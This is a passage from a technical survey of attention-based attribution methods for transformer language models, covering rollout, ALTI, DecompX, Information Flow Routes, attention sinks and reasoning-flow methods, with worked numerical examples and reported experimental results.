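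| Signed, unequal row sums | Net coefficients | Only in special cases | No | No | Only after separating positive and negative parts |
| A matrix on each edge | Exact as ordered matrix products | No | No | No | Only for a scalar summary, such as G |

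## What trained layers compute, compared with the assumptions

The theorems so far apply to a trained transformer only to the extent that their matrices describe its layers. Several groups have tested this by splitting a layer's recorded output into one vector per source token and measuring those vectors. Most of their results come from BERT and RoBERTa, encoders from the late 2010s that are very small by current standards, and may not hold for today's language models.

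### The length of the transmitted vectors

Rollout assumes that a head passes on every vector at the same scale. The norm-based analysis of Kobayashi and colleagues drops this assumption by replacing the weight A_h(i, j) with the length of A_h(i, j) W_h x_j, the vector that token j contributes. In the earlier example, the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, but the contributed vectors have lengths 0.08 and 0.4, which are 17% and 83% of the summed lengths, so the correction roughly reverses the two tokens' shares. For a whole layer, the analyst adds the heads' vectors before taking the length, so contributions from different heads can cancel.

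In BERT's most variable head, the longest transformed vector was about 13 times as long as the shortest. Rare words have longer transformed vectors than common ones (the rank correlation between rarity and length is 0.75), but the attention weights are almost unrelated to rarity (0.06). BERT therefore reduces the influence of common words like "the" mostly through the vectors and hardly at all through the weights. A rollout built from the weights leaves out the vectors' lengths, so it tends to overrate common words.

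### How much a position keeps of itself

Rollout also gives the residual connection exactly half the weight. The same group tested this assumption in *Incorporating Residual and Normalization Layers into Analysis of Masked Language Models*. For each position, they split the output of the attention step into a part from other tokens and a part from the position's own vector, which arrives through the residual connection and through the position's attention to itself. The mixing ratio is the length of the first part divided by the sum of both lengths. They averaged this ratio over all layers and tokens for 992 Wikipedia passages.

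| What the calculation includes | BERT-base | RoBERTa-base |
|---|---|---|
| Attention weights only | 97.1% | 95.8% |
| Attention weights and transformed vectors | 85.2% | 84.4% |
| Attention weights and a residual share of one half (rollout) | 48.6% | 47.9% |
| Transformed vectors and the actual residual vector | 22.3% | 19.6% |
| The same, with normalisation | 18.8% | 16.2% |

Rollout thus overstates the mixing by a factor of more than 2.5, and the error compounds with depth. With the average ratio for BERT-base, a random walk down 12 layers would never leave its starting position with probability 0.812^12, or about 8%, compared with 0.514^12, or about 0.03%, under rollout's assumption.

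The ratio is low for three reasons. First, the value-output maps shorten vectors. A rough estimate that merges each layer's heads puts them at about 88% of their original length in BERT-base and 80% in BERT-large. Second, heads put much of their attention weight on tokens whose transformed vectors are short. Third, normalisation multiplies each entry of a vector by a learned number, which increases the size of the residual vector relative to what attention adds.

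Replacing one half with a better constant would not be enough, because the ratio varies widely. In BERT-base it ranged from 1.3% to 61.3% across tokens and layers, and it was higher in early layers than in late ones. Hidden words, which BERT has to guess from context, had ratios of 19 to 30% in the middle and later layers, compared with 15 to 20% for tokens overall. The average also differed by model size, from 37% for BERT-tiny to 15% for BERT-large.

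BERT and RoBERTa normalise after each addition, which resets the length of the residual vector at every layer. Models that normalise before each block have no such reset, so the balance between the residual vector and the heads' output can change with depth. The 18.8% figure is good evidence against assuming a residual share of one half, but it isn't a reliable estimate of that share in a GPT-like model.

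### Normalisation

Normalisation looks like an obstacle to splitting a vector into contributions, because it divides by the standard deviation of the whole vector. However, its other steps (subtracting the mean and multiplying by the learned numbers) are linear. If u is the sum of the pieces u_j, and s(u) is the standard deviation recorded during the run, then

LN(u) = Σ_j γ ⊙ (u_j − m(u_j))/s(u) + β

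where m is the mean of a vector's entries, γ holds the learned scales, β is a constant vector, and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. The pieces on the right add up exactly to the real output. Each piece shares the same divisor s(u), so this is a description of one run. With a different input, the divisor would change.

*GlobEnc* (Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues, 2022) applied this formula to both normalisations in a BERT layer, the one after attention and the one after the feed-forward block. It left out the feed-forward block's own output because the block is nonlinear. It then took the length of each piece and multiplied the layers' matrices, as rollout does.

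To see which corrections matter, they compared several versions against a gradient-based score. This score multiplies each token's input vector by the gradient of the class score and takes the length of the result. The table gives the average rank correlation on three tasks: judging the sentiment of film reviews (SST-2), deciding whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI), and detecting hate speech (HateXplain).

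| Calculation in each layer | SST-2 | MNLI | HateXplain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights, residual share of one half (rollout) | −0.24 | −0.05 | 0.13 |
| Weights, measured residual share | 0.19 | 0.27 | 0.53 |
| Vector lengths, residual share of one half | 0.48 | 0.55 | 0.48 |
| Vector lengths, actual residual vector | 0.73 | 0.75 | 0.66 |
| The same, with the first normalisation | −0.21 | −0.06 | 0.08 |
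| The same, with both normalisations (GlobEnc) | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.72 |

Ordinary rollout has almost no correlation with the gradient scores, or a slightly negative one. Correcting either the vector lengths or the residual share improves the correlation, and correcting both improves it most.

Surprisingly, adding a real component of the model made the agreement collapse in the fifth row, and adding the next component restored it. A more complete description of a layer is therefore not necessarily better. One plausible reason for the collapse and recovery is that the first normalisation stretches a few entries, which then dominate the length of every piece, and the second normalisation shrinks them again. Gradient scores are themselves just another attribution method, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than an experiment on the inputs.

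### ALTI, step by step

Ferrando, Gállego and Costa-jussà (2022), in *Measuring the Mixing of Contextual Information in the Transformer*, objected to using lengths at all. A long vector can point away from the sum it belongs to, and a few outsized entries can dominate an ordinary Euclidean length. Their method, ALTI, measures how close each piece lies to the total instead. It has five steps:

1. Split the output y_i of the attention step, including the residual connection and the normalisation, into one vector T_i(x_j) for each source token j. The position's own vector includes the residual part. Apart from constant terms, these vectors add up to y_i.
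2. Compute the L1 distance from each piece to the output, d(i, j) = ‖y_i − T_i(x_j)‖₁.
3. Turn the distance into a closeness, max(0, ‖y_i‖₁ − d(i, j)). This is the amount by which the output would shrink if we took the piece away, or zero if it would grow.
4. Divide each closeness by the total for position i. The results form a matrix C whose rows sum to one.
5. Multiply the matrices of all the layers, R = C_L ⋯ C_2 C_1, and read off the row of the position from which the model makes its prediction.

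ALTI measures how much each token supports a layer's output but ignores opposition to it. Suppose three tokens contribute [3, 0], [−1, 0] and [0, 1] to a position. The output is [2, 1], with an L1 length of 3. The contributions' L1 distances from the output are 2, 4 and 2, so their closeness values are 1, 0 and 1, and ALTI gives shares of 50%, 0% and 50%. Shares based on vector lengths would be 60%, 20% and 20%. ALTI gives the second token nothing because its contribution points against the sum, even though removing it would raise the first entry of the output from 2 to 3.

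The matrices C are row-stochastic, so the theorems about stochastic matrices apply to ALTI just as they do to rollout. Ferrando and colleagues deleted the tokens that each method ranked highest and measured the average fall in the predicted probability. For BERT on SST-2, the fall was 0.074 with rollout's ranking, 0.174 with GlobEnc's and 0.317 with ALTI's. All three methods multiply their matrices in the same way, so the better rankings must come from better matrices.

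Most of that gain comes from taking the vectors' direction into account. ALTI scored 0.300 with Euclidean instead of L1 distances, but the same procedure with plain vector lengths scored 0.134. Adding the second normalisation made a negligible difference to ALTI, although it was crucial for GlobEnc. This is consistent with the suspicion that GlobEnc needed it mainly to correct a flaw in measuring by length.

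### DecompX and the feed-forward block

ALTI and GlobEnc still reduce every vector to one number per layer before they multiply. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, avoid this by carrying the vectors themselves through the model. At every layer they write each position's vector as a sum with one term for each input token:

x_i = Σ_k x_(i←k)

An attention step moves these terms just as it moves whole vectors, so token k's part of the attention output at position i is

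Σ_h Σ_j A_h(i, j) W_h x_(j←k)

In an attention-only model with fixed weights and no normalisation, this is the exact path expansion, grouped by input token. It therefore gives the right answer for the earlier model with two-entry vectors, where rollout wrongly gave both entries the same shares. However, every position now stores one vector per input token.

DecompX needs an approximation for the feed-forward block, whose nonlinear function f acts on one number at a time. It replaces f with a straight line through the origin with slope f(u)/u, where u is the recorded input. The line equals f at u, so the terms still add up to the true output.

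The total is right, but its division among tokens can be misleading because the method cannot credit a token for switching off an output. The original nonlinearity, for example, replaces negative numbers with zero. If token a supplies 6 and token b supplies −1, the input is 5, the slope is 1, and the tokens keep their contributions of 6 and −1. If token a supplies 2 and token b supplies −3, the input is −1, and both the output and the slope are 0. Both tokens then get a contribution of zero, although the output would have been 2 without token b.

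The model's constant bias vectors don't belong to any token, so DecompX divides each one among the tokens' terms according to how strongly it overlaps with each term. This rule is a convention, and dropping it barely affects the test results. Finally, DecompX passes the terms through the classifier on top of the model, which gives each token a positive or negative score for each class. The tokens' scores for a class add up to the model's score for that class.

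Modarressi and colleagues masked more and more of the tokens that each method ranked highest and averaged the model's accuracy over the masking levels, so a lower figure means a better ranking. On SST-2, accuracy was 67.1% for GlobEnc, 64.9% for GlobEnc with the feed-forward block added, 57.7% for ALTI, and 40.8% for DecompX. Part of DecompX's lead comes from including the classifier, since it is the only one of these methods that explains a particular class, and leaving out the classifier step worsened its results more than leaving out the feed-forward block or the biases. But even without all three, DecompX did better than GlobEnc. Reducing vectors to numbers between layers therefore makes the ranking measurably worse in its own right.

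### Different weights with the same output

A head's output doesn't always determine its attention weights. If A is the matrix of attention weights and T is the matrix whose n rows are the head's value vectors, the head's output before the output matrix is AT. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) calls the weights identifiable if only one A gives that output. They are not identifiable if some non-zero row vector v satisfies vT = 0, because adding v to any row of A leaves AT unchanged. The solutions v form the left null space of T, whose dimension is n minus the rank of T. With 128 tokens and value vectors of 64 entries, the rank is at most 64, so the null space has at least 64 dimensions.

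For example, suppose a head attends to three tokens whose value vectors have a single entry each, equal to 1, 2 and 3. The weights [0.25, 0.5, 0.25] give an output of 0.25 + 1 + 0.75 = 2. The weights [0.4, 0.2, 0.4] and [0.1, 0.8, 0.1] also give 2, because they differ from the first set by multiples of [1, −2, 1], which adds nothing to the output.

These alternative attention rows also sum to one. Adding a vector from the null space of T to a row preserves the output, but not necessarily the row sum. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (2024) makes this point and shows that a nonzero change can preserve both if the sequence is longer than the value vector's size plus one. Softmax weights are strictly positive, so a small enough change keeps them positive, and the new row is still a valid set of proportions.

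Brunner and colleagues responded to this ambiguity with effective attention, which removes from each row of A the component in the null space of T. This leaves the output unchanged. In the example, [0.25, 0.5, 0.25] becomes about [0.14, 0.29, 0.43], so token 3 ranks first instead of token 2, and the row no longer sums to one. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* proposes removing only the null-space component that also leaves the row sum unchanged, which gives [1/3, 1/3, 1/3]. This second projection can produce negative entries, as when it turns [1, 0, 0] into [5/6, 1/3, −1/6]. Either version can therefore produce a matrix that is not row-stochastic, and rollout's interpretation depends on that property.

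In BERT, the difference is largest for the separator token. Brunner and colleagues found that most of the attention to this token lies in the null space, which is consistent with the finding that its transformed vectors are short.

This is a problem for anyone who infers a head's weights from its output, but a smaller one for rollout, which starts from weights that the model computed. If we hold those weights fixed and change the value vector of token 2, the output moves by exactly 0.5 times the change. The head also cannot produce most of the alternative weights. If the keys are fixed, a row of weights depends only on the query. In BERT a query has 64 entries, and keeping the output the same imposes 64 conditions, so the weights typically cannot vary continuously without changing the output. The second definition in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification*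 therefore counts only alternatives that the head's query and key computation can produce.

### Weights that change with the input

All of these methods, from norm-based analysis to DecompX, take the attention weights from one run and hold them fixed. This is convenient because, as Elhage and colleagues note, a source token's effect on the head's output then depends only on that token's own vector. But a change to the input also changes the weights. If v_j = W_h x_j is the transformed vector of token j, a small change in the input changes the head's output by

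Σ_j A(i, j) δv_j + Σ_j δA(i, j) v_j

where δ marks a small change. Flow methods and decompositions cover the first sum only.

The second sum can be larger than the first and have the opposite sign. Suppose position 2 has scores of 1.39 and 0 with tokens 1 and 2, so the weights are 0.8 and 0.2, and the transformed vectors are the single numbers 1 and 6. The output is 0.8 + 1.2 = 2. If token 1's vector grew by 10% and the weights stayed fixed, the output would rise to 2.08. In the actual head, the key grows too, so the score rises to about 1.52 and the weights become about 0.82 and 0.18. The output therefore falls to 0.82 × 1.1 + 0.18 × 6, or about 1.98.

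Larger changes widen the gap. Deleting token 1 raises the output from 2 to 6, because position 2 then gives all its weight to itself. Subtracting token 1's contribution of 0.8 would instead predict a drop to 1.2. The 0.8 correctly describes how the head composed its output, but it provides almost no information about what would happen without the token.

We can partly extend the decomposition to the scores. A score is a product of two vectors, x_i and x_j, with a matrix between them. If we write each vector as a sum of pieces, the score is exactly a sum with one term for each pair of pieces, one from each vector. This could show, for example, that an induction head's score for a token comes mostly from information that an earlier head placed there. However, the softmax then converts the scores into weights, and each weight also depends on the scores of all the other source tokens.

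Gradient scores include the second sum, because differentiating the model also differentiates its attention weights. GlobEnc omits this sum, but its scores still correlate with gradient scores at 0.72 to 0.78. So for BERT on these three tasks, the changes in attention weights caused by tiny changes to the input probably don't affect the ranking of tokens much.

### Information Flow Routes

*Information Flow Routes* (Ferrando and Voita, 2024) extended contribution-based edges to decoder language models, including Llama 2 7B. It also treats attention weights as "prediction-specific constants". Its graph has two nodes per position and layer, for the vectors after the attention step and after the feed-forward block. The edges are the attention heads' contributions, the feed-forward block's output and the residual connections. An edge's importance is its closeness to the vector it helps to form,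 divided by the total closeness of all edges into that vector, as in ALTI.

The algorithm starts at the final vector of the position that makes the prediction. It keeps every incoming edge whose importance exceeds a threshold, moves to the nodes those edges come from, and repeats. Unlike rollout, it never multiplies importances along a path. A path of three edges, each with importance 0.05, passes a threshold of 0.04, although the product of the three importances is about 0.0001.

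An input token is in the graph exactly when some path to it has every edge above the threshold. Inclusion therefore depends on the narrowest edge on the best path, which makes the method closer to attention flow than to rollout. With the rollout factors of the running example as importances, a threshold of 0.3 keeps all three tokens for position 3, and a threshold of 0.5 keeps only token 3. Tokens 1 and 2 both drop out at 0.4, which is also the maximum flow for each.

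Unlike ALTI, the method computes a separate closeness for each head and then adds the results, so it can assign importance to a token whose net contribution is zero. Suppose the residual connection carries [2, 1] and two heads read the same other token, one adding [3, 0] and the other [−3, 0]. These cancel, but the first head's closeness is 1, the second's is 0 and the residual connection's is 3, so the link to that token gets an importance of 25%.

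Ferrando and Voita ran Llama 2 on 1,000 sentences of web text. Some of the most important heads in their layers mostly attended to the preceding token, and others joined the pieces of a split word. Feed-forward blocks, which rollout leaves out, were generally more important than any single head, and the one in the last layer was very important. The residual share varied widely. For the first full stop in a text, attention and feed-forward contributions were close to zero in all but the first and last few layers, so the vector passed through most of the model nearly unchanged. Rollout would have mixed it equally with its context at each of those middle layers.

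### Contributions and effects

A complete decomposition of a vector can still misrepresent how much each token affects the output. Suppose token 1 contributes [0, 5] to the final vector, token 2 contributes [1, 0], and the output layer uses only the first entry. Measured by length or by closeness, token 1 accounts for 83% of the vector, but the prediction depends entirely on token 2. DecompX avoids this error by including the classifier, but a token that adds 2 to the score of every class still has a large contribution to each score and no effect on the predicted probabilities. And if a review contains the word "terrible" twice, both occurrences may contribute heavily even though removing either one would not change the prediction.

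Comparing Information Flow Routes with activation patching shows the gap between contributions and effects. Activation patching replaces an internal vector with its counterpart from a contrasting input and measures how the output changes. In one test, GPT-2 should continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". The routes contained most of the heads that earlier patching experiments had found, plus several that were active in nearly every example but absent from the patching results. These extra heads disappeared when Ferrando and Voita subtracted the routes for sentences with three different names. They contribute to predicting some name, but not to choosing "Mary" over "John".

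Patching also has a weakness, because its results depend on the contrasting input. Ferrando and Voita used a task where the model must complete a span of years with a later year, and compared the routes for the original sentences with those for two contrasting versions. The heads known for this task looked as important as in the original sentences when the contrasting start year ended in 01, but less important when it ended in 00. Decomposition needs much less computation, taking about 5 seconds for 50 examples, compared with 8 minutes for an automated patching method. *The Same But Different* (2024), a study of multilingual language models, uses both methods because the routes don't require carefully matched pairs of inputs but tend to give larger circuits with more generic components.

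In *Harmonic Circuit*, Yu and Xia (2026) directly tested whether edges with large contributions affect the output. They used two models that write music as text, one of them a 7-billion-parameter model based on Llama 2. The task was to name the final chord of a progression that should return to its home key. For each piece, they computed contributions as in Information Flow Routes and selected the strongest edges leading to the prediction, always fewer than 6% of all edges between different tokens. They set the attention weights on these edges to zero in every head.

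Removing the selected edges made both models lose most of their ability to name the chord, whereas removing the same number of random edges changed almost nothing. The selected edges mattered more than random ones in nearly every piece for the larger model and in about three quarters of the pieces for the smaller, 190-million-parameter model. This is good evidence that edges with large contributions often have real effects. Random edges are an easy comparison, though, because most edges in a long text contribute very little. Yu and Xia did not compare their selection with the edges that have the largest raw attention weights, so the experiment doesn't show how much the decomposition improves on the weights alone.

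## Causal masks and attention sinks

In models that generate text, the causal mask pushes rollout and attention flow towards the first tokens of the text, whatever those tokens are.

### The first token absorbs the walk

Token 1 can attend only to itself, so the first row of every rollout factor is [1, 0, …, 0]. A walker that reaches position 1 therefore stays there, as it would if every step used the same causal matrix.

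Tracing a position back through one more layer can therefore never lower token 1's share. Let P be the product of the factors traced so far, and F the factor of the next layer down. Then

(PF)(i, 1) = Σ_m P(i, m) F(m, 1) ≥ P(i, 1) F(1, 1) = P(i, 1)

The inequality holds because the dropped terms, those with m ≠ 1, are nonnegative. The last step uses F(1, 1) = 1. In the running example, layer 2 puts 0.2 of position 2's weight on position 1. Layer 1 adds 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 from walks that stayed at position 2 in layer 2 and then moved to position 1, so token 1's share rises to 0.52. The same argument works for the first k tokens together, because a walker that enters the first k positions cannot leave them.

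The effect is large even if the heads have no preferences at all. Suppose there are ten tokens, and every position attends equally to itself and all earlier tokens, so that A(i, j) = 1/i. With two layers and no residual connections, the last position's weights on the first and last tokens are

- token 1: (1/10)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/10) ≈ 0.293
- token 10: (1/10)(1/10) = 0.01

If each of ten tokens attends equally to itself and every earlier token, the last position gives tokens 1 and 10 the same weight of 0.1 in each layer. But when the attention matrices of two layers are multiplied, without a residual term, token 1 gets 29 times as much weight as token 10. A third layer raises token 1's share to about 0.506.

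Residual connections slow the shift toward early tokens. With rollout factors, two layers give the last position shares of about 12% for token 1, 6% for token 9 and 30% for token 10, so the shares are high at both ends. After 12 layers, token 1 has 85% and token 10 has less than 0.1%. Attention flow is also biased toward early tokens, because they have more routes to the prediction.

### How depth and distance compete

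*On the Emergence of Position Bias in Transformers* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) analyzes attention-only networks with one head per layer and no residual connections. It proves that if the weight matrices meet certain bounds, every position's weight on token 1 approaches one as depth grows. After t + 1 layers, the weight on a later token j is at most C(1 − (j − 1)ε)^t, where C and ε are constants between zero and one.

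A sliding window, which lets each position attend only to a fixed number of preceding tokens, slows the convergence but doesn't change its limit. With a prefix mask, all positions can attend to the first K tokens. The weight then converges to those K tokens together, each with a positive share.

Many models also favour nearby tokens. One way to build this in is a decay mask, which lowers the score by an amount m for each token of distance, so the weight falls by a factor of e^(−m) per token. Along a path from position i back to token j, these factors multiply to e^(−m(i − j)), wherever the path stops on the way. The total weight at distance x is therefore roughly this factor times the number of paths. Since there are C(t + x, x) ways to divide a distance x among t + 1 layers, Wu and colleagues get, up to constant factors,

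C(t + x, x) e^(−mx)

where C(t + x, x) is a binomial coefficient. The expression peaks near x = t/(e^m − 1). If m = log 2, the weight in each layer halves with every token of distance, so a single layer favours the nearest token. But 12 such layers (t = 11) together favour tokens about 11 positions back. Adding layers moves the peak towards the start of the text, and a stronger decay moves it towards the end. Rotary position encoding, which rotates queries and keys by an angle proportional to their position, has a similar but much weaker effect in the theory.

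To see whether the bias affects predictions, Wu and colleagues trained small attention-only networks to read eight labelled items and then label a ninth, which belonged to the same class as one of the eight. In training, the matching item was equally likely to be at any position. In testing, they put the same item at two positions, gave it the correct label at only one, and compared accuracy when the correct label came earlier with accuracy when it came later. Deeper networks favoured the earlier position more strongly under every position encoding tested, while the decay mask and rotary encoding reduced this preference. In small networks, the mask's bias therefore affects predictions as well as the matrix product.

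Large language models often use information at the beginning and end of a long text better than information in the middle, a pattern called "lost in the middle". Herasimchyk, Labryga and colleagues (2026), in *A Structural Theory of Position Bias in Transformers*, link this pattern to architecture. Their rollout includes residual connections, and at finite depth it produces broad profiles that are often U-shaped, as in the ten-token example with two layers. Wu and colleagues saw a U-shape in retrieval accuracy only when their training data favoured the first and last positions and the network had a position encoding. The two results are compatible if the architecture creates an initial bias that training can strengthen or override, but Wu and colleagues' result suggests that the mask alone may not explain the pattern.

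In Herasimchyk and colleagues' analysis, collapse at infinite depth is no longer inevitable and depends on the cumulative amount of attention mixing. Rollout's random walk illustrates this if its coin selects an attention step in layer ℓ with probability α_ℓ < 1. If these probabilities have a finite sum over all layers, the walker has a positive chance of never moving. If the sum is infinite, the walker takes infinitely many attention steps and ends up at token 1, provided that every position's weight on token 1 stays above some fixed positive number. Rollout sets α_ℓ to one half in every layer, so it always falls in the second case.

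### What a receptive-field correction can remove

Abnar and Zuidema warned about this bias when they proposed rollout and flow, and advised anyone using the methods on a decoder to "first normalize based on the receptive field of attention". They gave no formula and did not test the idea. Metzger and colleagues describe the bias as favouring tokens predicted later, because those have more incoming edges. This is true of receiving positions, but when we compare input tokens for one fixed prediction, it favours the early ones.

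The simplest correction divides token j's score by the number of positions that can attend to it, n − j + 1. In the ten-token example without residual connections, this lowers token 1's score to 0.293/10 = 0.029 and leaves token 10's at 0.01, so token 1's advantage falls from 29-fold to about threefold. The rest remains because the count describes one layer, while the advantage compounds over several. *Hasse Diagrams for Attention* (Li and Guo, 2026) proves that the set of positions that can reach one another grows with depth until it stops changing. Under a full causal mask, this set is complete after one layer, so counting reachable positions can't account for the effect of further layers.

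A better baseline is the same calculation with uniform attention under the same mask. Dividing by it gives every token a score of exactly one in the ten-token example. For position 3 of the running example:

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 0.40 | 0.24 | 0.36 |
| Rollout with uniform attention | 0.32 | 0.24 | 0.44 |
| Ratio | 1.25 | 1.02 | 0.81 |

Token 1 still ranks first, and token 2 gets about what the mask alone would give it.

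This ratio measures how far the attention weights favour a token beyond the effect of the mask, whereas the original score includes that effect. Under rollout's assumptions, token 1 does supply 40% of the coefficients in position 3's final vector, partly because of the mask. The ratio is unstable in deep models. After 12 layers of uniform attention, the last of ten tokens has a baseline share of about 0.0008, so a tiny difference in its rollout share becomes a large difference in the ratio. A baseline built from uniform attention also cannot remove the effect of a model's learned tendency to attend to the first token.

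### Attention sinks are learned

Many heads learn to attend strongly to the first tokens. In *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks*, Xiao, Tian and colleagues (2023) introduced the term "attention sink" while studying models that process text continuously and keep only recent tokens in memory. The models did poorly once the first tokens dropped out of memory, even though those tokens often had little meaning. If token 1 takes 0.8 of a head's weight and we delete it, softmax spreads that 0.8 over the remaining tokens, making each of their weights five times as large.

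Xiao and colleagues trained two models with 160 million parameters, one of them with a dedicated sink token at the start of every training sample. The ordinary model needed several initial tokens in memory to remain stable, but the model trained with a sink token needed only that token. Its attention heads concentrated on the sink token throughout the layers.

Absorption onto token 1 in the product of attention matrices doesn't require a sink in any one of them. Uniform causal attention, for example, has no sink, but its product across layers still favours token 1. Wu and colleagues argue that sinks arise from the structure of the mask. They cite earlier findings that sinks appear on the first token of the whole text under a sliding window and on all the prefix tokens under a prefix mask, which are good evidence that the mask influences where sinks form. But their theorem is about the product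 across all layers, so it doesn't imply that any single head gives token 1 a large weight.

Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025) show in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* that a causal mask is not enough to produce a sink. They trained models of about 120 million parameters on 5 billion tokens each, varying only the length of the training passages. Models trained on passages of 128 tokens had almost no sinks. Sinks became much more common with longer passages, although the models reached similar validation losses.

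In another experiment, Barbero and colleagues used a model trained with a special marker always in the first position. About 91% of its heads gave that position an average attention weight above 0.3. When they left out the marker at test time, this share fell to 0.05% and the loss rose from 2.69 to 7.56. The causal mask was still in place, so the mask alone wasn't enough to sustain the large weights. It isn't necessary for them either, since BERT's heads give large weights to separators without a causal mask.

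Larger models have more sinks. For three models in the Llama 3.1 family, Barbero and colleagues counted the heads whose average weight on the first token exceeds 0.8:

| Model | Layers | Heads | Heads above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 1,024 | 46% |
| 70B | 80 | 5,120 | 73% |
| 405B | 126 | 16,128 | 78% |

The last column gives a share of heads. For the largest model, it implies that the first token receives at least 63% of the attention, averaged over all heads.

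Barbero and colleagues think that sinks are useful because they keep a deep model from mixing its tokens too much. They support this with a bound on how strongly a final vector responds to a small change in an input token, holding the attention weights fixed. The bound is a constant times the sum, over all paths, of the product of the attention weights along each path, with a term for the residual connection. This is essentially rollout's path sum, used as an upper limit instead of a share. Weight that goes to the sink is unavailable to paths between other tokens. If ordinary tokens receive 0.2 of the weight instead of all of it, a path with two attention steps between them has 1/25 of the weight it would otherwise have.

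In a test on Gemma 7B, they changed one word of a prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", and measured how far the change spread through the model. It spread much further when they removed the start-of-text marker. This fits the explanation, but the jump in loss for the small models suggests that removing the marker may also damage the model in other ways, which could cause some of the extra spread.

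### Why a sink can transmit little

Softmax makes a head's attention weights sum to one, even if no token is relevant. The head can still add almost nothing by attending to a sink with a short transformed vector, like BERT's separator token. Barbero and colleagues examined a head in the first layer of Gemma 7B that attends sharply to the previous token if it is an apostrophe, and otherwise to the marker at the start. In their example, the marker has the shortest value vector and the apostrophe has the longest. The extra softmax term in gpt-oss also lets a head add almost nothing, but without needing a token to act as the sink.

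*When Attention Sink Emerges in Language Models* (Gu, Pang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the first token's key and value vectors are much shorter than those of other tokens. Short keys would normally produce small attention scores, but the first token's scores are large because its keys point in nearly the same direction as the queries.

The causal mask is a second reason why a sink at the first position transmits little. The first token can't attend to any other, so its vector at each layer is the same in every text that begins with the same marker. A head that attends to it adds a fixed vector scaled by the attention weight, and only that weight can vary with the rest of the text.

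Rollout treats attention to the sink as if it carried as much information as any other attention. If every position gives token 1 at least 0.8 of its attention in each layer, each rollout factor moves the walker to token 1 with a probability of at least 0.4. After 12 layers, the other tokens together have at most 0.6^12, or about 0.2%, of each row's total, so the rows of the rollout table are nearly the same.

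If the first token's transformed vector were exactly zero and rollout's other assumptions held, we could correct this by deleting token 1's column from the final table and dividing each row by its remaining sum. In the running example, position 3's remaining shares of 0.24 and 0.36 become 40% and 60%. But the mask's bias then shifts to token 2, which has no other earlier token to attend to. In the ten-token example with two layers and no residual connections, token 2 would get 27% of the remaining share and token 10 1.4%. Methods that measure the transmitted vectors, such as ALTI, don't need this deletion because they already give a small score to a sink with a very short vector.

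### CAGE: paths through generated sentences

Language models that reason step by step generate intermediate sentences that become part of their input, so a prompt can affect the final answer through those sentences. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) traces these routes with a method called CAGE. In the paper's experiments, each node is a sentence of the prompt or of the generated text, and the graph has no layers. The edge weights come from an existing attribution method, which scores how much each earlier sentence affects a generated one. One method replaces the earlier sentence with end-of-sequence tokens and measures the fall in the log-probability of the generated text. Another multiplies attention weights by integrated gradients. CAGE sets negative scores to zero and divides each row by its sum.

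Let A be the resulting matrix, with rows of zeros for the prompt sentences. CAGE adds up the paths of every length:

Y = A + A² + A³ + … = A(I − A)^(−1)

The series ends after finitely many terms because every step leads to an earlier sentence. Suppose an answer gives 0.7 of its weight to an intermediate sentence and 0.3 to prompt sentence 2, and the intermediate sentence gives 0.8 to prompt sentence 1 and 0.2 to prompt sentence 2. Prompt sentence 1 then gets 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56, and prompt sentence 2 gets 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.44. Earlier methods, which Walker and Ewetz call row attribution, keep only the answer's direct weights on the prompt, so prompt sentence 1 gets 0.

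This walk also moves towards the start of the text, but it stops at the first prompt sentence it reaches. If every generated sentence gave equal weight to everything before it, all the prompt sentences would get equal shares. The graph itself therefore doesn't favour early prompt sentences, although the underlying attribution method may.

Walker and Ewetz compared CAGE with row attribution on Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models of 3 to 8 billion parameters, using five attribution methods. On arithmetic problems padded with irrelevant sentences, they measured the proportion of necessary sentences whose share was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE did better in 17 of 20 comparisons, with an average improvement of 40%. With the sentence-replacement method on Qwen 3 4B, CAGE raised the proportion from 0.19 to 0.44. In deletion tests on three datasets, removing the sentences CAGE ranked highest lowered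 the probability of the original output faster in all 120 comparisons, though some differences were as small as 0.001.

They also claim that removing the row normalisation consistently worsens the results. Their figures for Qwen 3 8B support this for sentence replacement, where the main deletion score rises from 0.186 to 0.212 (lower is better). For attention times integrated gradients, however, the score improves slightly without normalisation, from 0.351 to 0.346.

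These experiments show that including paths through the generated text is useful. They don't test whether influence multiplies along those paths, because row attribution leaves the paths out. A direct test would change an intermediate sentence and check whether the prompt's effect on the answer falls by the predicted amount. Walker and Ewetz present CAGE as an abstraction, not a description of the model's internal computation.

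### FlowTracer: flow as a training signal

FlowTracer is the method that *How Does Reasoning Flow?* proposed in June 2026 for assigning credit to tokens in reinforcement learning. It averages attention over all heads in the middle third of the layers. The edge from token i to a later token k has weight W(i, k), the average attention that k gives to i. For each token, the method computes h(i), the total weight of all paths from i to the answer, with h = 1 for the answer tokens. It then rescales each edge:

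W′(i, k) = W(i, k) h(k)/h(i)

The weights leaving each token now sum to one, and edges that don't lead to the answer get zero weight. This applies the earlier rescaling by path totals in the other direction. If token i has edges of 0.6 to token a and 0.2 to token b, with h(a) = 0.1 and h(b) = 0.5, then h(i) = 0.06 + 0.10 = 0.16. Token b gets 0.10/0.16, or 62.5%, of the flow from i, although its original edge is weaker. FlowTracer divides one unit of flow equally among the question's tokens and sends it forward to the answer, without computing a maximum flow. It scores each token by how much flow passes through it.

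Flow runs only from earlier tokens to later ones, so none enters the first token, which keeps only its initial share however much attention it receives. Attention sinks later in the text could still distort the scores. The tokens with the most flow are often punctuation, line breaks and repeated symbols, and attention weights alone can't show how much information these tokens pass on.

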